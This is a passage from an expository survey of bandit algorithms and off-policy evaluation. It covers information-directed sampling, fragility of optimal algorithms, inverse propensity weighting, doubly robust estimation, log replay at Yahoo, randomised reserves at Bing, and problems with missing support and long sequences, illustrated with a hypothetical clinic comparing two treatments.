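Researchers rediscovered the method several times but mostly regarded it as a rule of thumb. Ren and Zhang attribute its revival to the strong experimental results that Chapelle and Li published in 2011. Within two years, other researchers proved that it attains the Lai and Robbins bound for success-or-failure rewards.

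### Paying for information

Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling take only actions that might be the best. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) showed that this can lose a lot of reward. In one of its examples, exactly one of K actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. Another action, number 0, gives 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action. Action 0 never gives more than 1/2, so it can't be the best, but trying it once reveals the winner. With K = 100, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling test the candidates one at a time and fail about 50 times on average. A learner that begins with action 0 loses less than one unit of reward.

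Information-directed sampling makes this choice by calculation. In each round, the learner uses its current beliefs to work out two quantities for every possible way of mixing the actions. One is the expected regret of the round. The other is the expected information gain, meaning the reduction in uncertainty about which action is best, measured by entropy. The learner then picks the mix with the lowest ratio

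$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^{2}}{\text{expected information gain}}$$

With 100 candidates, a guess has an expected regret of 0.99 and an information gain of about 0.056, so its ratio is 17.5. Action 0 has nearly the same expected regret, 0.97, but its information gain is ln 100, or about 4.6, so its ratio is 0.2.

Counting information in this way also leads the learner to try actions that more short-sighted planners never try. Suppose a safe action succeeds half the time. A risky action succeeds either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, and the learner gives the higher rate a probability of at most 1/4. No single result could then make the risky action look better than the safe one. The knowledge gradient rule values a trial by how much it would improve the very next decision, so it gives a trial of the risky action no value and never makes one. Information-directed sampling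 counts the uncertainty the trial would remove, so it keeps choosing the risky action with some probability.

In Russo and Van Roy's simulations, their method did better than upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, even on standard problems that have no revealing actions. But it can require a lot of computation when there are many actions, and it needs a prior belief about how the actions' rewards are related.

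### Earning reward and finding the best action

All these algorithms aim to earn reward while learning. A company that runs a trial with 200 patients to decide what every later patient will get wants instead to identify the better treatment with as little risk of error as possible. Researchers call this problem best-arm identification. In some versions the number of samples is fixed, and in others the learner may stop once its chance of error is below a given level.

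Splitting the 200 patients equally gives about a 0.08% chance of choosing the wrong treatment and loses 20 successes during the trial. Under Lai and Robbins's formula, A would get only about 51 of the 200 trials, which would halve the loss but raise the chance of error to about 0.4%, by a rough normal approximation. As the trial grows, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of patients under an equal split, but no faster than a power of T if A gets only a multiple of ln T trials. A learner that avoids losses well is therefore slow to become certain about the actions it avoids.

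### Long sequences of choices

In a game or a maze, reward often depends on a whole series of choices. Suppose an attempt consists of 20 choices between two options, and only one of the 2^20 possible strings earns a reward. A learner that chooses at random needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. A learner that mostly repeats its usual string can do far worse. If that string is wrong in ten places and the learner makes each choice at random with probability 0.1, an attempt succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 17 trillion. Upper confidence bounds over whole strings don't help, since the learner has to try each string once before the bounds are informative. If all the wrong strings look alike, even a learner that never repeats a string needs about 524,000 attempts on average.

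The search becomes easier if the learner can see partial progress. Suppose 20 rooms stand in a row, each with two doors. One door leads to the next room and the other ends the attempt, and the reward lies beyond the last room. Choosing doors at random still takes about a million attempts. But the learner can now tell when a room is new, so a novelty bonus can encourage it to explore by adding an artificial reward, such as 1/√n on the nth visit to a room.

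The learner also needs a value function, which estimates the total reward, including bonuses, that it can still collect from each room. A bonus in room 12 then raises the value of the doors in rooms 1 to 11 that lead there. If the bonus affected only the choice immediately before it, the learner would have no reason to take the 11 steps to room 12. Once the bonuses in familiar rooms wear off, the learner walks straight to the furthest room it has reached and tries a new door. It picks the wrong door first in about half the rooms, so it finds the reward after 11 attempts on average and 21 at most.

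Thompson sampling is another way to direct the search. In the general version that Ortega and Braun describe, the learner draws one possible environment from its beliefs and follows the policy that would be best there. For large problems, a developer can approximate this by training several value functions on randomly altered copies of the data and picking one at random for each attempt.

The learner has to keep the same function for the whole attempt. Suppose every room also has an exit with a small, certain reward, and one function in ten puts a higher value on the unexplored rooms. A learner that keeps its function reaches the furthest known room about once in ten attempts. If that rate holds, it finds the big reward after about 110 attempts. A learner that picks a new function in every room gets past 12 exits only once in 10^12 attempts.

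Novelty is useful only if it leads towards reward. A screen in room 3 that shows random digits is new on every visit, so its novelty bonus never shrinks and the learner may stay there. Counting visits also fails when almost every situation is slightly different, as with camera images, unless someone decides which differences matter. Russo and Van Roy give a related example without noise. A shop may show a customer any selection of its products, and showing all of them is always best. A rule that rewards learning the customer's complete ranking will withhold her favourite to find out her second choice, then withhold both to find out her third.

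Sampled value functions fail in a different way. Functions trained by the same method on nearly the same data may all predict that there is nothing beyond the last known room. The learner then treats their agreement as certainty and never checks. Groups of reward models can share errors in the same way.

Theory gives little indication of how long such searches take. Researchers have proved logarithmic lower bounds on regret for Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential choice, but *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the period before such a bound applies can be arbitrarily long.

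### When the measure of uncertainty is wrong

Every method in this section assumes that the learner can measure its own uncertainty. Even when it can, algorithms that attain the Lai and Robbins bound are vulnerable to early bad luck, because they explore only as much as the bound requires. Suppose B fails on its first k tries. Under kl-UCB, B's score stays below 0.6 until ln t reaches about 0.92k. The clinic therefore neglects B until about round 100 after five failures, and until about round 9,500 after ten. Ten straight failures have only a 1 in 10 million chance of happening, but if they do, nearly all of the first 10,000 patients get the worse treatment.

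Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that a bad start by the best action is the most likely cause of very large regret. For rewards that follow a normal distribution, the probability that an optimal algorithm's regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x. For A and B, where rewards are 0 or 1, their formula has it falling faster, about as x^(−1.76). Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extended the analysis to much broader classes of rewards and noted that in a clinical trial, these rare cases of large regret may mean giving many patients the worse treatment.

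The risk grows quickly if the learner is overconfident. Fan and Glynn considered an algorithm that assumes normally distributed rewards with a certain variance. If the true variance is twice as large, the probability of regret above x falls only as 1/√x, and the expected regret grows roughly as √T or faster, rather than as ln T. If it is four times as large, the expected regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). Even with the right variance, the algorithm is overconfident if it treats correlated rewards as independent, because ten similar results in a row then contain much less information than it assumes. If each reward has a correlation of 0.5 with the same action's previous one, the probability of regret above x falls only as about x^(−1/3).

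Fan and Glynn recommend exploring more than would minimize expected regret. Doubling the exploration term changes the tail of the regret distribution from 1/x to 1/x², which leaves a margin for error if the assumed variance is wrong or the results are correlated. It also doubles the expected regret when the model is correct, and they proved that no algorithm can get such a thin tail with less expected regret. A developer therefore has to decide how far to trust the model before there is enough data to test it.

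A wider margin may not be enough if the model has the wrong form. In Langford's example of two contexts and two actions, an additive model predicted 0.7 for the untried action, which was worth 1, and the learner preferred an action worth 0.8. If the learner has 10,000 observations of each of the other three context-action pairs, an upper confidence bound that assumes the additive model is correct adds only about 0.08 to the prediction, so the learner still doesn't choose the untried action. The bound accounts for uncertainty about the model's parameters but not about its form. Thompson sampling has the same weakness. A clinic whose prior rules out a success rate above 0.6 for B will never give B if it knows that A's rate is 0.6.

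*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) describes how much error is tolerable in a linear model. If the model's errors are unlimited, the regret of standard algorithms can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does for a greedy learner. For suitable algorithms, regret stays logarithmic if the error for each action is less than half the gap between that action and the best one. The model must therefore be nearly exact about good actions but can be quite wrong about bad ones. Checking this condition requires knowing the gaps, which the learner is trying to estimate.

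## Estimating an untried policy from logged data, from 2000

Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling guide what a learner does next. Off-policy evaluation lets a clinic use its records to estimate how well an untried policy would have done, without the delay of a trial or the risk that a bad policy harms patients.

In a hypothetical log of 1,000 patients, a clinic assigned each patient at random to treatment A with probability 0.9 or treatment B with probability 0.1. It gave A to 900 patients, of whom 540 recovered, and B to 100, of whom 80 recovered. These counts match the true success rates exactly, so any error in the estimates below comes from the method and not from chance. The clinic is now considering a target policy that gives B to 90% of patients and A to 10%. The true value of that policy is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.78. The average reward in the log is 620/1,000 = 0.62, which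 estimates the value of the logging policy instead.

### Weighting the rows

Survey statisticians had met the same problem earlier. If a pollster interviews one townsperson in ten and one villager in a hundred, averaging the answers would give the town too much weight, but she can correct this by counting each townsperson's answer ten times and each villager's a hundred times. Horvitz and Thompson published the general rule in 1952, which is to weight each answer by one over the probability of including that person in the sample. Metropolis, Ulam and others had described a related technique, importance sampling, by 1949. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) credits Precup, Sutton and Singh with introducing it to off-policy reinforcement learning in 2000.

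In a log, the propensity is the probability with which the logging policy took the recorded action. The importance weight is the target policy's probability of that action divided by the propensity. Inverse propensity weighting multiplies each reward by its importance weight and averages the results:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPW}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid x_k)}{\pi_0(a_k\mid x_k)}\,r_k$$

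where row k holds the context x_k, the action a_k and the reward r_k, π is the target policy and π_0 is the logging policy. In the clinic's log, each A row has a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and each B row a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The 540 successes with A count as 60 and the 80 with B count as 720, so the estimate is 780/1,000 = 0.78.

This works because the propensity, π_0, cancels. The logging policy takes an action with probability π_0 and the weight multiplies the reward by π/π_0, so on average the action contributes π times its reward, as it would under the target policy. The clinic therefore doesn't need a model of how the illness responds to treatment.

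Weights can also depend on the context. In the earlier example, doctors gave A to nine in ten mild cases and B to nine in ten severe cases, so the raw success rates, 0.76 for A and 0.68 for B, made the worse treatment look better. To estimate the value of always giving B, the clinic ignores the A patients and weights the mild B patients by 1/0.1 and the severe ones by 1/0.9. The mild B patients are 5% of the log and the severe ones 45%, so the estimate is 0.05 × 0.95/0.1 + 0.45 × 0.65/0.9 = 0.8, which is correct. The same calculation for A gives 0.6.

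However, the estimate is noisy. In the log of 1,000 patients, one more or one fewer recovery with B moves it by 0.009. Its standard error is about 0.077, compared with 0.013 if the clinic had treated 1,000 patients under the target policy. Treating about 29 patients under the target policy would give an equally precise estimate.

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, studied sequences of decisions, where the weight is the product of one ratio per decision. They analysed the bias and consistency of several such methods for problems small enough to store a separate value for each situation, and their new methods outperformed two standard ones in tests. One of their ideas, which Csáji (2006) sets out in *Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, is to weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it. If a patient receives B at two visits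 and the ratio is 9 each time, the second visit's outcome has a weight of 81, but the first's has a weight of only 9. Over long sequences, even these products become unmanageable.

### The direct method and its correction

The direct method averages a reward model's predictions r̂(x, a) over the actions the target policy would take. Suppose the target policy chooses A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. If the model predicts 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.78. If the model wrongly predicts 0.5 for B, the estimate falls to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51.

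The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weighted rows to correct it. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman proposed this form for surveys in 1976, and Dudík and colleagues brought it to policy learning in 2011. For a target policy that may itself randomise, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, write it as

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x_k)\,\hat r(x_k,a)+\frac{\pi(a_k\mid x_k)}{\pi_0(a_k\mid x_k)}\bigl(r_k-\hat r(x_k,a_k)\bigr)\right]$$

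The first term is the direct estimate, 0.51. The second is the weighted average of the model's errors on the logged rows. The model predicts 540 successes with A and the clinic recorded 540, so these rows add nothing. It predicts 50 successes with B and the clinic recorded 80, so these rows add 9 × 30/1,000 = 0.27. The total is 0.78.

The estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the model is right. If the propensities are right, the second term estimates the average error the model makes on the target policy's actions, and adding it back removes that error, however large it is. If the model is right, its errors on the logged rows average zero for each action in each context. They still average zero when multiplied by the wrong weights, so the second term doesn't change the direct estimate on average.

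The table shows the clinic's estimates when the reward model, the propensities or both are wrong. The clinic's true propensity for B is 0.1, and the true value of the target policy is 0.78.

| Model's prediction for B | Assumed propensity of B | Direct method | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.510 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.780 | 0.428 | 0.780 |
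| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.510 | 0.428 | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.510 | 1.856 | 1.185 |

When the model and the propensities are both wrong, their errors multiply. An assumed propensity of 0.2 halves the weight of the B rows, so the correction removes only half of the model's error and the estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135 too low. That is still closer to the truth than either of the other methods. But an assumed propensity of 0.04 makes the weights 2.5 times too large, and the doubly robust estimate rises to 1.185, which is impossible for a success rate and further from the truth than the direct method's 0.51. Dudík and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three estimators is always best.

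A reward model also reduces noise, because the large weights now multiply the model's errors instead of the full rewards. Even when the model wrongly puts B at 0.5, the standard error in the clinic's log falls from 0.077 to 0.044, and with the correct model it falls to 0.036. These figures assume that the clinic fitted the model to other data, as does the proof by Dudík and colleagues. The clinic can do this by splitting the log and fitting the model on one part.

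### Tests with known answers

Dudík and colleagues tested the three estimators in 2011 on nine public classification datasets with 4 to 26 classes and 214 to 20,000 examples. They trained a classifier on half of each dataset, with all its labels, and used it as the target policy. On the other half, they computed the classifier's true error rate, hid the results of all but one random guess per example, as described earlier, and estimated the error rate from the remaining data, using a linear model as the reward model. They repeated the hiding and estimation 500 times.

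They also used the partly hidden data to train new classifiers, filling in the missing scores by weighting or the doubly robust method. The table gives results for three of the datasets. The middle columns show each estimator's typical error (root mean squared error), and the last two show how often the new classifiers were wrong.

| Dataset | Direct | Weighting | Doubly robust | Classifier trained by weighting | Classifier trained by doubly robust |
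|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter (26 classes, 20,000 examples) | 0.213 | 0.049 | 0.030 | 93% | 61% |
| Optdigits (10 classes, 5,620 examples) | 0.175 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 64% | 9% |
| Glass (6 classes, 214 examples) | 0.147 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 67% | 50% |

Nearly all of the direct method's error was bias, since a linear model couldn't capture where the classifier went wrong. The direct method still had a lower error than weighting on the two smallest datasets. In the glass data, the random guess matched the classifier's on only about 18 of the 107 test examples, and weighting ignores the rest. The doubly robust estimator had a lower error than weighting on seven datasets, the same error on one and a slightly higher one on another, so the paper's claim of a uniform improvement is a little too strong.

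The difference was much larger in training. With 26 classes, weighting assigns a loss of 26 to a wrong guess and 0 to each of the 25 hidden guesses. These losses are right on average, but a training algorithm can learn very little from them about any one example. The doubly robust method uses the model's predictions for the hidden guesses and corrects the prediction for the revealed one.

Another test used records of visits to a web portal from 3,854,689 browsers, with a true average of 23.8 visits each. The researchers drew samples in which some kinds of user were more likely to appear than others, then tried to estimate the true average from them. Averaged over sample sizes, the doubly robust estimator had 13.6% lower error than weighting.

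In both tests, the researchers set the propensities and gave the estimators the correct values. The results therefore show how much a reward model reduces noise. They don't test the protection against wrong propensities, which is supported by the proof instead.

### Replaying a log at Yahoo

So far the target policy has been fixed. An algorithm such as Thompson sampling is harder to evaluate, because each of its choices depends on the rewards of its earlier ones, and the log contains the rewards of a different policy's choices. Companies often tested such algorithms on a simulator of their users, but any error in the simulator distorted the result.

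Li and colleagues (2010) studied a simpler approach called replay in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) had already sketched it. Replay requires a log in which the system chose among K actions uniformly at random. For each row, the evaluator gives the algorithm the context, and the algorithm chooses an action. If that action matches the logged one, the algorithm receives the logged reward and learns from it. Otherwise the evaluator skips the row without updating the algorithm. The estimate is the average reward over the matching rows.

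Each row matches with probability 1/K, regardless of the context or what the algorithm has seen so far. The matching rows are therefore a fair sample of the situations the algorithm would meet in use, and Li and colleagues proved that any sequence of events is exactly as likely in replay as it would be live. A single replay can still give a misleading estimate. Suppose the first user determines, with equal probability, whether an algorithm will always show an article that everyone clicks or always show one that nobody clicks. Its expected click rate is 0.5, but every replay gives 0 or 1, so the evaluator has to average many replays.

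The test took place on Yahoo's front page, where a panel highlighted one news story from a pool of about 20. For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo showed randomly chosen stories to a small group of visitors and logged about 40 million events, of which a replay would use around 2 million. Over the same days, another group saw whichever story a deployed algorithm ranked highest. Replaying that algorithm's choices on the random log gave click rates very close to those measured live, both for individual stories and for each day. Live visitors grew less likely to click on a top story they kept seeing, so the researchers had to count repeated views of a story as one.

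Li and colleagues then compared replay with live results for three learning algorithms. Editors' rules, which the log didn't record, sometimes forced a story onto the page and shifted the live click rates from day to day, so they checked whether the ratio of replayed to live clicks moved together for different algorithms. For two simple algorithms it did, with a slope of 1.019 over 16 days. For a simple and a personalised algorithm, the slope was 1.113 over 18 days. They conclude that replay preserves the ranking of algorithms, which is plausible when the algorithms' results differ widely. But a distortion of around 11% could reverse the ranking of algorithms with similar results, and in another of their tests the two best algorithms differed by only about 4%.

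Replay skips all but one row in K, so it works best with few actions. *The Use of Bandit Algorithms in Intelligent Interactive Recommender Systems* (2021) still applied it to Yahoo's news data, where the pool never exceeded 50 articles. Replay can also use a log with unequal propensities if the evaluator discards extra rows at random. For the clinic's target policy, that means keeping all 100 B rows and about 11 of the 900 A rows.

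### What the log must contain

These estimates depend on three conditions. The analyst must know the propensities or be able to estimate them. The logging policy must give a nonzero probability to every action the target policy may take, a condition called support, because reweighting can't supply data on actions missing from the log. Finally, nothing outside the recorded context may influence both the choice of action and the reward.

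A violation of the last condition is easy to miss. Suppose the doctors who gave mild cases mostly A kept no record of severity. An analyst would see that half of all patients received B, assume a propensity of 0.5 for everyone, and get the misleading values of 0.76 for A and 0.68 for B. The log would look normal, with plenty of rows for each treatment. However, if the doctors had used a random draw and recorded its probability for each patient, 0.1 or 0.9, the weights would be right and the estimates would be 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, even if the analyst didn't know what the probabilities were based on.

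*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives a real medical example. Among 700 patients with kidney stones, open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But surgery did better on both small stones, by 93% to 87%, and large ones, by 73% to 69%. Doctors had used surgery mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat. Splitting the records by stone size corrects for this, but only because someone recorded the size. Some other difference between the patients that no one recorded could reverse the result again.

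### Logs without recorded randomness

*Active Learning with Logged Data* (2018) treats data with known propensities and data with unknown propensities as separate research problems. Many commercial logs are of the second, harder kind, because the system showed whatever it ranked first, without randomizing. Strehl and colleagues showed in 2010 that such logs can be usable if the system changed over time. If a clinic gave every patient treatment A in January and treatment B in February, with equal numbers of patients, its log has the same expected weighted average as one from a clinic that tossed a coin for each patient. The analyst can estimate the propensities by counting how often each action occurred in each context.

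This method relies on changes in the policy instead of randomness, so everything else must stay the same. If February's patients were sicker, the estimate would attribute their worse outcomes to B. The clinic also must not have switched because of the results it was seeing. Strehl and colleagues assume that the policies don't depend on the data in the log, and they doubt that any general method could work without a similar assumption.

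Estimated propensities are least reliable for rare actions, which also have the largest weights. Strehl and colleagues therefore divide by a threshold τ whenever the estimated propensity is smaller than τ. With τ = 0.05, clicks on an advertisement shown on a page 1% of the time get a weight of 20 instead of 100, so they count for a fifth of what they should. If the estimated propensities are accurate, the method undervalues rarely tried actions but does not, on average, overvalue any policy.

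They tested this on a month of data from an advertising company, with about 880,000 advertisements, 35 million events for training and 19 million for testing. At τ = 0.05, the policy they trained had an estimated click rate of 0.0132, compared with 0.0111 for choosing at random among the advertisements that had appeared on the page. A conventional predictor that could choose any advertisement scored 0, though on a much smaller test, and a check showed that its choices were implausible. At τ = 0.01, the trained policy's estimate rose to 0.0193, which was still below the actual click rate of 0.0213 for the company's existing system. That comparison isn't fair, because the estimate is deliberately low and assumes a different selection of available advertisements, but the study gives no evidence that the new policy would have beaten the old one.

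### Randomising one setting at Bing

Bottou and colleagues, who worked on advertising for Microsoft's search engine Bing, found in its logs that users clicked on the second advertisement on a page more often when the top one had a high predicted click rate, 7.5% of the time instead of 6.2%. The effect reversed when they separated pages by the predicted click rate of the second advertisement. With a high predicted rate for the top advertisement, clicks on the second fell from 5.1% to 4.8% in the low group and from 18.1% to 15.6% in the high group. The likely explanation is that people who are looking for something to buy click more on everything. Their intention affects both the predictions and the clicks, and the logs don't record it directly.

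The researchers randomised one setting instead of trying to list every such influence. An advertisement appears above the search results only if its score exceeds a minimum, called the reserve. For each page, the system multiplied these minimums by a random number that averaged 1 and usually lay between about 0.5 and 1.7. Over five weeks it logged 22 million pages. A user's intention can't affect the random number, so the researchers could estimate the effect of higher or lower reserves by reweighting the pages. For lower reserves, for example, they gave more weight to pages that had drawn a low number.

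A second group of pages ran with reserves about 18% lower to test the method's estimates. The measured numbers of advertisements, clicks and revenue per page matched the estimates closely. A third group ran without randomisation to measure the effect of randomising. Randomising slightly increased the number of advertisements shown above the search results, but the differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant.

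The Bing team reported two kinds of uncertainty separately. The first comes from having too few pages, and more of the same data reduces it. The second comes from settings that the random numbers rarely reached, and only widening the range of those numbers reduces it. To estimate the second kind, the team dropped the rows with the largest weights and calculated the most that leaving them out could change the result.

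The researchers could also base the weight on the page instead of the random number, because users see the advertisements but not the number, and many different numbers produce the same page. If the old settings produce a given page 22% of the time and the new ones would produce it 34% of the time, its weight is 34/22, or about 1.5, even if the particular number behind it was rare. This gave accurate estimates over a noticeably wider range of reserves from the same log. Adding a model that predicts clicks reduces the noise further, and Bottou and colleagues point out that this is the doubly robust estimator in another form.

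These estimates leave out effects that take time to develop. A user who sees too many irrelevant advertisements may learn to ignore them or change search engines, and advertisers may change their bids. The system drew a new number for each page regardless of who was viewing it, so the log can't show how a user would respond to months of lower reserves. The company would need a long trial on separate groups of users to find that out.

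### Exploration that pays for later evaluation

A random draw at logging time meets all three conditions. The system sets the probabilities, so it can record them and keep each one above zero. The draw depends only on those probabilities, so no hidden feature of the patient or user can influence it. Dudík and colleagues call a log with exact recorded probabilities "perfect logging", and warn that engineering constraints often prevent it in web search and advertising. Li and colleagues' unrecorded editorial rules are an example.

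Forced exploration therefore has a benefit besides correcting the learner's current estimates. If B had been worse than A by 0.2, giving it to 100 patients would have resulted in 20 fewer successes, but the clinic could use the log to evaluate any policy that chooses between A and B based on the recorded context, including policies nobody had thought of at the time. A conventional trial needs new patients for each policy, and Bottou and colleagues say that one trial at Bing typically took a couple of months.

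Exploring less loses fewer successes but makes the log less useful. If the clinic had given B to 1% of its patients instead of 10%, it would have lost only 2 successes, but the standard error of a weighted estimate for always giving B would have risen from about 0.09 to 0.28, making a success rate of 0.8 hard to tell from one of 0.5.

The choice of learning algorithm matters for the same reason. A clinic that uses upper confidence bounds takes one action with certainty in each round, so its log contains no randomness to reweight. Thompson sampling, like a language model that samples its text, gives each possible action a probability that the system can record. Weighting each row by the inverse of its recorded probability also removes the negative bias that Nie and colleagues found in plain averages, provided the probabilities never reach zero. However, a good learner soon makes some of these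 probabilities very small. In the earlier example, Thompson sampling chose B about 3% of the time at round 1,000, so each B row would have a weight of about 33 in an estimate of the value of always giving B.

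## Where estimates from logs fail, and the case for caution, from 2015

Weighting gave the right answer on the clinic's log because the clinic had tried B on 100 patients. If the clinic had given everyone A, the same formula would estimate the value of the policy that gives B to 90% of patients as 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, although the true value is 0.78. The log would have no B rows, so the formula would in effect count every B patient as a failure.

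### Actions missing from the log

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) proved in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that this error, which a larger log doesn't reduce, equals the target policy's expected reward from the missing actions, here 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The direction of the error depends on how the clinic scores its results. If a recovery scores 1 and a failure scores 0, always giving B has an estimated value of 0, the lowest possible. If a recovery scores 0 and a failure scores −1, the estimate is still 0, but this is now the highest possible. A clinic that adopts the policy with the highest estimate would always give A under the first scoring and always give B under the second, with no evidence about B in either case. Sachdeva and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where plain weighting did much worse after they shifted the rewards from the range [0, 1] to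 [−1, 0].

The average importance weight shows how much of the target policy's probability is on actions that appear in the log. It should be close to 1 if the log includes every action the target policy might take. In a log with only A, every row has a weight of 0.1, and the missing 0.9 is the probability that the target policy gives to B.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways to learn a policy from such a log: forbidding the missing actions, filling in rewards for them, and considering only policies whose average weight is close enough to 1. The filled-in rewards can come from a reward model or be the lowest reward possible. The researchers tested these methods on image-classification data and credit-card fraud data, setting every propensity below 0.01 to zero. Forbidding the missing actions did poorly, probably because the best action was often among them. Assuming the lowest reward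 usually did somewhat better. The average-weight restriction and the doubly robust method did well on both datasets. The doubly robust method got worse as the researchers removed input features from its reward model, but the restriction was unaffected because it uses no reward model.

### A few rows with large weights

Suppose a clinic gives B with probability 0.5 to most patients, but with probability 0.001 to the 1% who have a complication. B succeeds 80% of the time in both groups, and the clinic wants to estimate the value of always giving B. Patients who get B have a weight of 2 if they don't have the complication and 1,000 if they do.

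About one in every 100 logs of 1,000 patients will contain such a patient. The other 99 give an average estimate of 0.792, which is slightly too low. If a log does contain one such patient and that patient recovers, the estimate rises by 1. The average over all possible logs is 0.8, so the estimate is unbiased, but the clinic has only one log. The true standard error of the estimate is about 0.095. In 99 logs out of 100, the clinic would calculate a standard error of about 0.031, because it can use only the patients in its log and none of them is of this rare kind.

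Clipping caps the weights at some maximum. With a cap of 10, the true standard error is about 0.031, and the estimate is too low by 0.008 on average. The smaller standard error outweighs that bias here, but if 20% of patients had the complication, the same cap would make the estimate about 0.16 too low. Strehl and colleagues' threshold on small propensities, described earlier, works the same way.

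Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where w_k is the importance weight of row k. Suppose the clinic that gives B with probability 0.1 happens to give it to 110 patients instead of 100, and the success rates are still exactly 0.6 and 0.8. Plain weighting then estimates the target policy's value at 0.851, because there are too many rows with a weight of 9. The self-normalised estimate is 0.782, close to the true 0.78. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, point out that this estimate always stays within the range of the rewards. As a ratio of two random sums it is generally biased, but with full support it converges to the truth as the log grows.

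Without full support, self-normalising can hide the problem. In the log with only A, it gives an estimate of 0.6 for every policy that sometimes uses A, even one that gives B to 90% of patients. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) warns that it can also favour policies that choose actions missing from the log. Suppose the log contains only A, which succeeds on 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones, and the two kinds of case are equally common. If a new policy gives B to all the severe cases and A to the mild ones, the severe cases in the log get a weight of zero, and the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.8 regardless of how B affects those patients.

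Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, studied logs in which the same context rarely occurs twice and nobody knows how reward depends on context. They proved that, for such logs, the worst-case squared error of any estimator is at least a constant times the average squared weight divided by the number of rows. Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator already achieve this minimum, apart from the constant, so doing much better requires some knowledge of the rewards.

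Their SWITCH estimator uses a reward model only where the weight exceeds a threshold, and weights the rest as usual. In the clinic, a model that predicts 0.6 instead of 0.8 for B patients with the complication would make the estimate too low by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, compared with 0.008 for clipping. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proved that a version of this estimator has the lowest possible worst-case error, up to a constant factor, when there are no contexts. With enough data, that version uses only weighting.

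A common check on the weights is the effective sample size, which is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. The clinic's original log of 1,000 patients has an effective sample size of about 123. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting an estimate when this number is below 1% of the rows. The check catches logs dominated by a few rows. But a log from the clinic with the rare complication would usually pass easily, with an effective sample size of about 495, because the row with a weight of 1,000 is usually missing.

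### Long sequences

Because a sequence's weight is a product of ratios, even a small difference between the policies can ruin the estimate. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two options with a fair coin at every step, and the target policy prefers one of them 66% of the time. Each step raises the average squared weight by about 10%, so after 100 steps it is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. The average weight is still 1, but half of all logged sequences have a weight of about 0.005 or less. A developer would need roughly 13,800 logged sequences to learn as much as from one sequence run under the target policy.

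Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the doubly robust estimator to this case by treating each step as a separate bandit problem. The estimate starts at the last step and works backwards:

$$\hat V_t=\hat v(s_t)+\rho_t\left(r_t+\hat V_{t+1}-\hat q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Here s_t is the state, or what the learner knows at step t, and ρ_t is the importance ratio for that step alone. The term q̂ is the model's prediction of the total reward from taking action a_t and then following the target policy, and v̂ is the average of q̂ over the target policy's actions. Later rewards count in full here, although Jiang and Li also allow discounting.

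Suppose each patient visits the clinic twice, with a new random choice of treatment each time, so the target policy averages 2 × 0.78 = 1.56 successes per patient. With 1,000 patients, the estimate that weights each reward by the decisions up to that point has a standard error of about 0.26. The doubly robust version with a perfect model reduces this to 0.11. Treating 1,000 patients under the target policy would give a standard error of 0.019.

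The noise grows even with a perfect model. The model removes the noise from which treatments the patients happened to receive, but their recoveries are still partly random, and the ratios multiply that randomness. Each extra visit multiplies the variance by about eight. Jiang and Li acknowledged this limit and proved that in certain settings no unbiased estimator can do better. Like the one-step version, their estimator stays unbiased even if the model is wrong, provided that the propensities are correct, the log has full support and the model was fitted to separate data.

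Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoided the long product by comparing how often the two policies visit each state. In their example, a learner moves around a circle of states. The logging policy moves clockwise with probability 0.6, say, and the target policy moves anticlockwise with probability 0.6. Over 100 steps, the average squared weight of a whole sequence is about 5 million. But both policies visit every state equally often, so only the choice made in the current state needs correcting, and the weight is 1.5 or 0.67 however long the process runs.

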